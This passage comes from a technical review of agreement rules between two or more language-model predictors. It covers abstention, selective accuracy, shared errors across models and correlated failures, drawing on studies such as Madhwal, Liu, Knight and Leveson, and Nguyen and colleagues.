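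Coverage differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With Phi-4-mini, all three roles agreed on 89.3% of questions in ARC, a school science test, but with Mistral 7B they agreed on only 40.2% of questions in BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

Madhwal and colleagues also kept the evidence constant. Nine models answered 1,433 questions that each required several facts, and they did so without documents. Each model answered each question once directly and once through a series of sub-questions. The system released the direct answer if the two final answers had the same meaning, and abstained otherwise.

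Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 had than the first African American player in the major leagues. Its direct answer was 142. With sub-questions, it identified Willie Mays with 660 and Jackie Robinson with 141, and correctly gave the difference as 519. Because the two answers differed, a system that required agreement would have withheld the wrong one. The sub-questions contained no facts about the players, but they supplied a plan that a person had checked. An ordinary system would have to generate its own plan. In a separate audit of 120 plans generated by a 72-billion-parameter model, 85.8% were valid.

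Madhwal and colleagues treated the rule as an error detector. Precision is the share of withheld direct answers that were wrong, so accuracy on mismatches is one minus precision. Recall is the share of wrong direct answers that the system withheld. The table compares the rule with self-consistency, which takes seven answers from the same direct prompt and abstains if too few agree. The figures are for the version of the rule that puts all the sub-questions in one prompt, and are averages over three of the six question sets.

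| Model | Precision: rule / self-consistency | Recall: rule / self-consistency | AUROC: rule / self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.90 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

The high precision for the smaller models is partly due to their high error rates. Qwen3-8B's direct answers were wrong on about 88% of these questions, so withholding answers at random would have a precision of about 0.88. The advantage over self-consistency was large only for Llama-3.3-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with self-consistency.

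One baseline is to ask the model a follow-up question, whether it is sure of its answer. This uses 1.3 times as many tokens as a single direct answer, while the disagreement rule uses 5.6 times as many. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, the hardest question set for most of the models, the disagreement rule had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the follow-up question. On CRAG, another question set, the follow-up question did better, at 0.74 against 0.67, because GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer directly and through the evidence-grounded pipeline. Abstaining if either check failed raised the AUROC on CRAG to 0.81.

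### Why the reliability multiplier is not accuracy

Madhwal and colleagues summarise the link between agreement and correctness with a "reliability multiplier":

reliability multiplier = right direct answers that match / right direct answers that do not match

GPT-5.1 has a multiplier of 42 on Mintaka, an easier question set. The formula leaves out wrong answers, so this does not mean that a matching answer is 42 times as likely to be right, or that 42 of every 43 matching answers are right.

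Suppose a model's two answers match on 98% of questions where the direct answer is right and on 98% where it is wrong. Of every 100 right direct answers, 98 match and two do not, so the multiplier is 98/2 = 49. But a match doesn't make the direct answer any more likely to be right. If 30% of all direct answers are right, so are 30% of those that match.

To obtain selective accuracy, one also needs to know how often wrong answers match. Write a for the accuracy of the direct answers, m₁ for the share of right answers that match and m₀ for the share of wrong answers that match:

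selective accuracy = a·m₁ / [a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀]

The multiplier is m₁ / (1 − m₁), so it determines m₁ but not m₀. For GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, 97.7% of the correct answers match (m₁), but so do about 68% of the wrong ones (m₀). Answering only when the answers match therefore raises accuracy from 86.2% to just 90.0%.

Madhwal and colleagues do report coverage, so the multiplier can be converted into selective accuracy by dividing the number of matching right answers, a·m₁, by coverage. The table gives the results for five combinations of model and question set. It omits GPT-5.1 on the other two sets because the published figures for them are inconsistent with one another.

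| Model and question set | Direct accuracy | Multiplier | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, Mintaka | 86.2% | 42.0 | 93.6% | 90.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1, FRAMES | 72.4% | 9.5 | 79.3% | 82.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 65.0% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 73.7% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9% | 5.3 | 64.9% | 69.9% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MuSiQue | 24.5% | 1.7 | 26.2% | 59% | 12% |

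The largest gain in accuracy comes with the smallest multiplier. Llama-3.3-70B's matching answers were more than twice as accurate as its direct answers overall, though there were few of them. (The mismatch figures are less certain than the rest. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, a separate breakdown in the paper gives 18% instead of 24%.)

Madhwal and colleagues conclude from the multiplier that agreement becomes a stronger sign of accuracy as models get larger. Much of the increase occurs because larger models give matching answers more often in general. On Mintaka, 93.6% of GPT-5.1's answers match, so the multiplier would be 93.6 / 6.4, or 14.6, even if matching had nothing to do with correctness. The observed multiplier is 2.9 times that baseline. On MuSiQue, the ratio to baseline is also 2.9 for GPT-5.1 but 4.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, so by this measure agreement distinguished right answers from wrong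 ones better for the weaker model.

### Comparing the studies

The table puts one result from each study side by side. A dagger marks a figure calculated from published ones.

| Study and pair | Different evidence? | Questions | Accuracy alone | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy on mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues: whole publication / retrieved pages | yes | 133 per publication; number of publications not reported | 89.7% / 92.3% | 84.4% | 94.3%† | 77%† |
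| Setiawan: closed-book / good passages, Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | yes | 500 | not reported / 53.2%† | 24.6% | 79.7%† | 51.9%† |
| Zhang and colleagues: database query / direct answer, WikiTableQuestions | mainly for long tables | test size not reported | 64.7% / 62.6% | 50–72%† | 69–100%† | 30–54%† (query) |
| Ren and colleagues: Direct / Evidence roles | no | 23,120 | 74.1% / 74.4% | 79.2% | 81.8% | not reported |
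| Madhwal and colleagues: direct / sub-questions, GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | no | 282 | 53.9% / 54.3% | 64.9% | 69.9%† | 24%† |

Selective accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so it is a poor basis for ranking the pairs. Of the pairs with a definite figure, the clinical-trial system has the highest, but its search agent was already right on 92% of cells. GPT-5.1's matching answers were right only 70% of the time, but that was 16 percentage points better than its direct answers.

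Comparing the improvements doesn't solve the problem either, because a predictor that starts at 92% cannot gain 16 points. Comparing the answers each rule withheld is a little fairer. The clinical-trial queue contained 40% of the errors and 13% of the right answers, while the sub-question check withheld about 58% of GPT-5.1's errors on MuSiQue and 16% of its right answers. By that measure the sub-question check looks better, even though its two predictors had the same evidence. But the difference could come from the tasks, since one involves copying values from a document and the other recalling chains of facts.

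The coverage figures measure slightly different things. Ahuja and colleagues include cells that both agents left empty and exclude some matching values that the verifier could not reproduce. Setiawan includes answers released without a usable second answer. Ren and colleagues report an average over 25 combinations, while each row from Setiawan and from Madhwal and colleagues describes one model on one question set.

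Scoring also differs. Setiawan required an exact match with the reference answer, as did Zhang and colleagues. Ahuja and colleagues and Madhwal and colleagues used language-model judges, but only Ahuja and colleagues gave partial credit. Most of Ren and colleagues' questions are multiple choice or yes/no, which makes answers easy to score but also makes it more likely that both systems give the same wrong answer.

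The most important comparison for the agreement rule is between pairs that use different evidence and pairs that use the same evidence. None of the five studies tested both kinds of pair on the same questions with the same models, so their figures don't establish which works better. Ren and colleagues' results show that two sets of instructions can be enough for a gain of seven or eight points, so a gain of that size from a retrieval pipeline would not show that the separate evidence caused it.

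## When both predictors give the same wrong answer

The agreement rule cannot catch a shared error, so its value depends on how often the two predictors make different mistakes. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, a similar approach for software in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a control system compares the outputs. They conjectured that the teams' independence would make identical faults much rarer.

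In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

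Some students made equivalent mistakes. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Other programs had unrelated faults but failed on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult special cases for several parts of the problem. Knight and Leveson counted joint failures whether or not the outputs were identical. All the students worked from the same specification, so the experiment tested different predictors with the same evidence.

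A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had explained how programs written separately could fail together, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

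P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs will normally fail together more often than that. (In Liu's formula for two question-answering models, the term ρ · a(1 − a) is this variance.)

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered programs written by two different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of hard inputs:

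P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) · (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent predictors would.

Suppose half of an analyst's questions ask for a detail buried in a long report and half ask for a total that draws on many pages. A whole-document model gets 35% of the details and 5% of the totals wrong, while a search pipeline gets 5% of the details and 35% of the totals wrong. Each is wrong on 20% of questions overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, two whole-document models both fail on 6.25% of questions, while the whole-document model and the pipeline both fail on only 1.75%, compared with 4% if errors were fully independent. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing an end-to-end model with an evidence-grounded pipeline,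 but it holds only if the two tend to fail on different questions.

### Where shared errors come from

Language models train on overlapping collections of text, so they often learn the same falsehoods and habits. Liu gave a panel of four models a physics question about the number of revolutions in a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. All four set up the calculation in the same way and answered 2,500, while the answer key gives 3,536.

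Models can also lack the same facts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option questions without any documents. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Two other questions depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and at most one model got each right. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) warns that when two models review web pages, an error caused by a shared knowledge cutoff or a gap in the sources can survive both reviews.

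Two predictors may also share a component. If both use the same language model, they can misread a sentence in the same way, even if one reads it in a full report and the other in a retrieved passage. If both use the same search index and it omits page 143 of the annual report, both may output the loan's old due date. A builder can't always tell from the names of two models whether they are really different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer that have no publicly stated relationship but gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

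The pipeline can retrieve a document containing the same error that the end-to-end model learned in training. Suppose a news article gave the wrong due date for a loan. The end-to-end model learned the date from that article, and the pipeline's search retrieves it. Both predictors output the wrong date, and the pipeline cites the article as its source. This is more likely when an error has been widely copied, because it has more chances to enter both the training data and the search index.

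An ambiguous question can lead both predictors to the same unintended reading. "The largest loan" might mean the largest original amount or the largest amount still owed. If the analyst meant the amount still owed and both predictors use the original amount, they will agree on the wrong loan. One shared error in Liu's panel was of roughly this sort. All four models gave a heat of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity in another unit, as 11.44 kilojoules per gram.

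If the answer key is wrong, two predictors that are both right will appear to share an error. One option in the Colombian test read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the 15 models chose the answer in the key. This kind of mistake makes an agreement rule look less accurate than it is, but doesn't affect the answers the system gives to users.

Predictors can also start with different answers but end up with the same wrong one because one sees the other's output. The medical consultation study described below measured this effect.

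### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures shared error as how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. This excludes matching correct answers, which become more common as models improve. The models received the same questions and no separate evidence.

On HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. A second collection, from Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face was above chance, as were 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

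Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies. According to the HELM regression, two models from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for two models of average accuracy.

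Even if better models match more often when both are wrong, they can produce fewer shared errors in total because they are both wrong on fewer questions. If two average models both fail on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, shared errors make up 9% of all questions. If two better models both fail on 8% and match on 74% of those, the figure is 5.9%. Improving both models therefore reduces shared errors, but by less than their individual accuracies suggest.

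Uniform chance is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models may choose certain list positions more often. Kaihua Ding's audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that kept each model's own distribution of wrong option letters. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences |
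|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The samples are very small, and some of the questions may be faulty. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong, including one on which they all chose D but the answer key lists B.

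Ding also shuffled the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content across all orders on only 35% of the questions. Both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini chose option D about 15% of the time, although it was correct on a quarter of the questions. Two predictors that favor the same position could therefore agree for a reason unrelated to the question. Giving them the options in different orders and comparing the content of their answers would turn many of these agreements into disagreements.

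Overlap was even higher on the Colombian test, where models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be a pairwise figure, so it is not directly comparable with the 60% on HELM. The most common answer among all 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

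### Error rates, correlation and the co-failure ceiling

A builder can reduce joint failures by making the predictors more accurate or by making their errors less correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects for models that judge whether claims are true. They define false agreement as both models accepting a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

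false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

The same formula gives the joint failure rate of any two predictors. In the earlier example with related errors, the predictors failed on 25% and 30% of questions and failed together on 15%, a correlation of 0.38. Reducing the correlation to 0.28 would lower joint failures to 13.1%. Keeping it at 0.38 but making each predictor five percentage points more accurate would lower them to 11.6%.

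Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal states whether a claim is true, and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both probes in a pair judged true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a builder would do better to measure candidate pairs than to rely on the models coming from different companies. Both models in every pair judged the same claims with no separate evidence.

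Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. How often this happens sets a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

The check would miss the error in the loan example. If both predictors output 2029, both will probably accept "the loan falls due before 2030" and reject "the loan falls due in 2030 or later". These answers are wrong but don't contradict each other. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions in their written answers revealed between 30% and 78% of false agreements.

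With more than two predictors, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three predictors each get two of four questions wrong. They might all fail on question 1 and each fail alone on one other question. Or each pair might fail together on one of the first three questions, and none fail on question 4. The individual error rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three predictors fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

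In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) argues that if a system always releases one of its models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, where β is the rate at which every model fails, however the system chooses among them. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%.

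An agreement rule's selective accuracy can exceed this ceiling because the rule abstains when every predictor is wrong but their answers differ. The ceiling still limits the share of all questions that the system can answer correctly, even if it sometimes chooses one of the predictors' answers after a mismatch.

Question format has a large effect on β. The 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions included none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the options and had the models write out their answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). The multiple-choice result is weak evidence of what the models know, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would almost never all miss the same question.

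Multiple choice can still be the more dangerous format for an agreement rule, despite its lower β, because two wrong answers are more likely to match.

### The shared-error floor

Liu measured the benefit and limit of agreement among four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work, and the system answered only if all four agreed. The models had no separate evidence.

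| Benchmark | Accuracy of the most common answer | Coverage when unanimous | Selective accuracy when unanimous | Unanimous errors, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |

On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 425 of 500 questions, and only two of those answers were wrong. On GPQA, it was unanimous on 26 of 198 questions, and six of those answers were wrong. Unanimous errors were rare as a share of all GPQA questions, but they made up almost a quarter of the released answers because the panel seldom agreed.

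The last column shows the shared-error floor, the errors that no agreement signal can detect. Requiring four models to agree instead of three still helps, but four is the strictest setting.

Adding another model can lower the floor. For a panel of M models, Liu's formula is

floor = s^M · P(all M models are wrong)

where s is again the chance that an erring model gives the popular wrong answer. With the values used earlier for two predictors (an accuracy of 0.725, a correlation of 0.38 and an s of 0.77), the floor is 9.0% for two models and 2.7% for four.

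The formula may overstate the benefit of larger panels because it uses one value of s for every question. On a question with a very tempting wrong answer, s may be close to 1, and adding models then helps little. The formula predicted a floor of 0.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, but the measured floor was 4.0%. A more detailed version that allowed for several popular wrong answers predicted 2.2%, about half the measured rate.

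Liu inspected all six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were grading mistakes, such as marking "1, 2, and 4" as different from "1, 2, 4". Counting these as right raises selective accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%. The other four included the heat of formation given in a different unit and the synchrocyclotron calculation. In each of these cases, the models gave the same answer because they had applied the same convention or assumption.

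These examples also help explain why GPQA had a lower floor than MMLU-Pro. Liu describes both tests as multiple choice, but the GPQA answers in the examples are written-out values instead of option letters. If the models had no options to choose from, their wrong answers could vary more.

### When predictors read each other's answers

Agreement loses much of its value if the predictors consult each other first. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer four-option medical questions. Each model analysed the question alone and voted. One of them then summarised the three analyses in a short report, and all three voted again after reading it. A final step chose the system's answer, usually the one the majority voted for.

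In one test, the three models were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the questions were 2,000 items from a Vietnamese medical benchmark.

| | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.6% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 86.3% | 73.5% |
| Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | 5.4% | 20.9% |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.681 | 0.574 |

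Consultation doubled the number of unanimous answers and almost quadrupled the number that were unanimous but wrong. If the initially unanimous answers stayed the same, the additional ones were right only about 61% of the time. The AUROC fell most of the way to the chance level of 0.5. The system's final answers were right 69.7% of the time, barely better than Qwen's first vote alone.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same decline when all three agents used one model. Across three models and two benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57. Replacing the summary with the agents' full analyses did not prevent the decline.

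After consultation, dissenting agents abandoned correct answers at nearly the same rate as wrong ones. When the initial vote was two to one, the dissenter adopted the majority's answer in 59–72% of cases where the dissenter had been right and 63–78% of cases where it had been wrong.

A simulation separated this effect from the rise in unanimity. The AUROC was about 0.55 when dissenters switched at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, but stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 when only the wrong dissenters switched, with almost the same number of unanimous votes. So convergence does little harm if it comes from better reasoning, but these agents mostly followed the majority.

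Faulty answer keys do not explain the result. On a larger set of 11,094 Vietnamese questions, Nguyen and colleagues removed 192 for which at least 90% of answers were the same option but the key listed a different one. The direction of every finding stayed the same.

The initial votes were still informative, so a system can allow consultation and use the votes recorded beforehand to decide whether to abstain. Likewise, an end-to-end model and a pipeline should both answer before they share a conversation history or a summary.

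### Does different evidence prevent shared errors?

Most of these studies compare closed-book models, which answer the same question without documents. A defender of the agreement rule can reply that the measured correlations may not apply to an evidence-grounded pipeline, because it can look up a fact that both language models have learned incorrectly.

That is a good reply for errors of memory. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, three depended on a missing document or a recent ruling, and documents might have helped with two more. Each of the other five was ambiguous, involved a disputed legal doctrine, or had a faulty option or a correct answer of the form "both" or "none". Different evidence would not have removed those causes of error.

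| Source of shared error | Effect of different evidence | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood or gap in training data | removes it if the pipeline finds the right document and uses it | newer or better-trained models |
| Same language model | leaves errors of reading and reasoning | a different model in one pathway |
| Same search index | removes it if one predictor receives the whole document | a separate index |
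| False document that matches a learned falsehood | leaves it | sources with separate origins |
| Ambiguous question | leaves it | asking the user to clarify |
| Wrong answer key | leaves it (a measurement error) | inspecting the shared errors |
| One predictor sees the other's answer | leaves it | recording both answers before any exchange |

When different evidence removes a shared error, the two answers differ, so the agreement rule abstains instead of answering. Removing the error also requires the pipeline to use its evidence, which some pipelines do not do.

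Setiawan's experiment partly supports the reply. Comparing passage-based and closed-book answers blocked most of the answers based on misleading passages. However, Setiawan had planted the errors in those passages, and a planted error will seldom match something false that the model has already learned. Misinformation copied across the web is more likely to match, so the check would protect less well against it.

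Several studies of question-answering systems report enough figures to calculate how strongly the errors of two pathways are related. The table lists the results alongside Liu's averages for panels without separate evidence. The first three rows treat every answer as either right or wrong.

| Pair | Different evidence? | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
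| Ahuja and colleagues: whole publication / retrieved pages | yes | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues: database query / direct table answer | mainly for long tables | 22.5% | 13.2% | 0.40 |
| Pyo and colleagues: program / direct table answer | no | 11.0% | 5.3% | 0.33 |
| Liu: models from different families | no | not reported | not reported | 0.47 |
| Liu: repeated samples of one model | no | not reported | not reported | 0.68 |

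Using different evidence doesn't guarantee that two predictors will make different errors. The two agents in the clinical-trial system of Ahuja and colleagues have the most clearly different evidence of any pair, but also the highest error correlation. The whole-publication agent failed on about 88% of the cells that the search agent got wrong.

The table can't show whether different evidence helps, though, because the tasks and models differ too. The clinical-trial agents' errors might have been even more closely related if both had read the whole publication, but Ahuja and colleagues did not report such a pair.

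Billa's speech experiments used the same language model in both systems and varied how the evidence was represented, but not its source. Even with different representations, Ultravox and its matched cascade almost always chose the same wrong topic when both misclassified a news story.

To test directly whether using different evidence reduces shared errors, a researcher could give the same questions to two whole-document predictors and a retrieval pipeline, all built on one language model, and count the identical wrong answers in each pair. The researcher would then repeat the comparison with different models. If the pipeline were as accurate as the second whole-document predictor but repeated fewer of the first one's wrong answers, the difference in evidence would be the likely reason.

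## How well agreement works as a confidence measure

Agreement between the two answers is a yes/no signal, so all matching answers get the same confidence rating. If an analyst has time to act on only half of them, agreement cannot show which ones are more likely to be correct.

Agreement between two systems can be converted into a probability of being correct only by measuring how often their matching answers are right on questions with known answers. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this measurement for two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro, on 321 multiple-choice sample questions from the American medical licensing exam. Both models answered in early 2025 without documents, so the comparison is between different models with the same evidence.

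The models chose the same option on 257 questions (80.1%), and 244 of those answers were right (94.9%). On the other 64 questions, DeepSeek-R1 was right 53 times (82.8%) and o1 pro nine times (14.1%). An answer from DeepSeek-R1 therefore has a probability of about 0.95 of being right when the models agree and about 0.83 when they disagree. Agreement alone can't give a finer estimate than these two values.

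With m₁ and m₀ again standing for the shares of right and wrong answers that match, the AUROC of a match is

AUROC = (1 + m₁ − m₀) / 2

DeepSeek-R1 gave 297 right answers, 244 of which matched, and 24 wrong answers, 13 of which matched. The AUROC is therefore 0.64, and more than half of the model's errors passed the check.

### Scores with more than two levels

Using more predictors allows more levels of agreement. Lowering the requirement for Liu's four-model panel from four matching answers to three raised coverage on OlympiadBench from 53.4% to 71.8% and reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 88.8%. The added answers were right about 78% of the time.

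When all sampled answers agree, counting votes cannot separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers per question from one model, Qwen3-8B, on medical exam questions. Before the system retrieved any documents, all eight samples agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a standard set. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong.

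Wang and colleagues therefore went beyond counting votes and measured whether the eight explanations supported one another. They also searched for documents that contradicted the answer and had the model answer eight more times with those documents. Across three question sets, the majority answer changed in 14.0–26.5% of cases where it had been wrong, but only 3.3–5.5% of cases where it had been right.

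The two checks together had an AUROC of 0.685 on MedQA's unanimous answers, where the vote alone has an AUROC of 0.5. The model's token probabilities did almost as well, at 0.680, and combining all three signals gave 0.730. The search for contrary evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for generating the original answers. Token probabilities required almost no extra computation, but they were unreliable outside the unanimous group, and their AUROC on all MedQA questions was 0.400.

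With only two models, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* gets a graded score from p₂, the probability that the second model would have given each of the T tokens in the first model's answer. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp[ −(1/T) · Σ log p₂(token t | question and earlier tokens) ]

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the perplexity is 100, which suggests an error. Cross-model entropy instead averages how widely the second model spreads its probability over all possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the first model chose:

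CME = −(1/T) · Σ Σ p₂(v) log p₂(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. An operator can set a threshold anywhere on either scale.

The paper tested seven small models in pairs, with both models in each pair given the same evidence. Each figure in the table is the average AUROC over pairs in which the second model's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first's. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

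| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Ten samples from the first model, grouped by meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Plain match between the two models' answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

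The plain match beat both cross-model scores on all four sets, despite its tied scores. The cross-model scores are graded, so their threshold can be adjusted, and they take less compute because the second model does not have to write its own answer. A system that already runs a second predictor in full would not save that compute. In such a system, it would make sense to use perplexity to rank the matching answers, but the paper did not test this combination.

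Graded scores can also fail badly. When Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions with passages, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. The paper attributes this to the similarity of the two models, which were right on 65% and 64% of the questions and may have lacked the same knowledge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's own perplexity did even worse, at 0.30, with no second model involved. Qwen also scored only 0.466 when judging OLMo-7B, although their accuracies differed by 13 points. The paper acknowledges that perplexity penalises unexpected wording as well as wrong facts, so the score may partly have measured how the answers were phrased. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording and scored 0.766 for the Mistral and Qwen pair.

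### Equal coverage and equal cost

A second predictor is worth running only if the pair does better than the better of the two could do alone. A fair comparison uses the same questions, the same coverage and about the same amount of computing. At full coverage, the baseline is the more accurate predictor. At lower coverage, the baseline is that same predictor answering only when its confidence is above a threshold, which is set so that it answers as many questions as the agreement rule does. The computing spent on the second predictor could also be used for a larger model or more samples.

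Agreement can look far better than it is when it is judged by how well it identifies the weaker predictor's correct answers. On GSM8K, a match with Qwen-7B identified Llama-1B's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.985. But Llama-1B was right on only 37% of the problems, so a rule that answers only when the two models agree could answer at most 37% correctly, while Qwen-7B alone would answer 90% correctly.

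The medical exam shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The matching answers were 16 points more accurate than o1 pro's answers overall but only 2.4 points more accurate than DeepSeek-R1's (94.9% against 92.5%). Zhou and colleagues found that the 2.4-point difference was not statistically significant and concluded that the matching answers were accurate mainly because DeepSeek-R1 was.

DeepSeek-R1 is the right model to compare with, but one percentage covers the 257 questions where the answers matched, and the other covers all 321 questions, including those 257. The same 244 right answers and 13 errors therefore count toward both percentages, whereas the test Zhou and colleagues used assumes separate samples.

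DeepSeek-R1's accuracy is 94.9% on matches and 82.8% on mismatches. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so a match is some evidence that the answer is correct.

Zhou and colleagues do not report the count needed to compare agreement with DeepSeek-R1's own confidence, which is the number of errors among the 257 answers in which DeepSeek-R1 was most confident. The 257 answers selected by agreement contained 13 errors, while 257 chosen at random would contain about 19. Confidence would be the better measure if its 257 answers contained fewer than 13 errors.

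Abstaining on the mismatches may not be desirable. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 53 of them and wrong on 11, so releasing its answers is better than abstaining unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 4.8 times the benefit of a right one.

*Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (Zakrzewski, Shpir and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with softmax confidence at equal coverage. The model tested receives a 3D scan of a room and a phrase such as "the chair by the window", and picks out the object. For 7,749 queries, the room contained several objects of the same kind.

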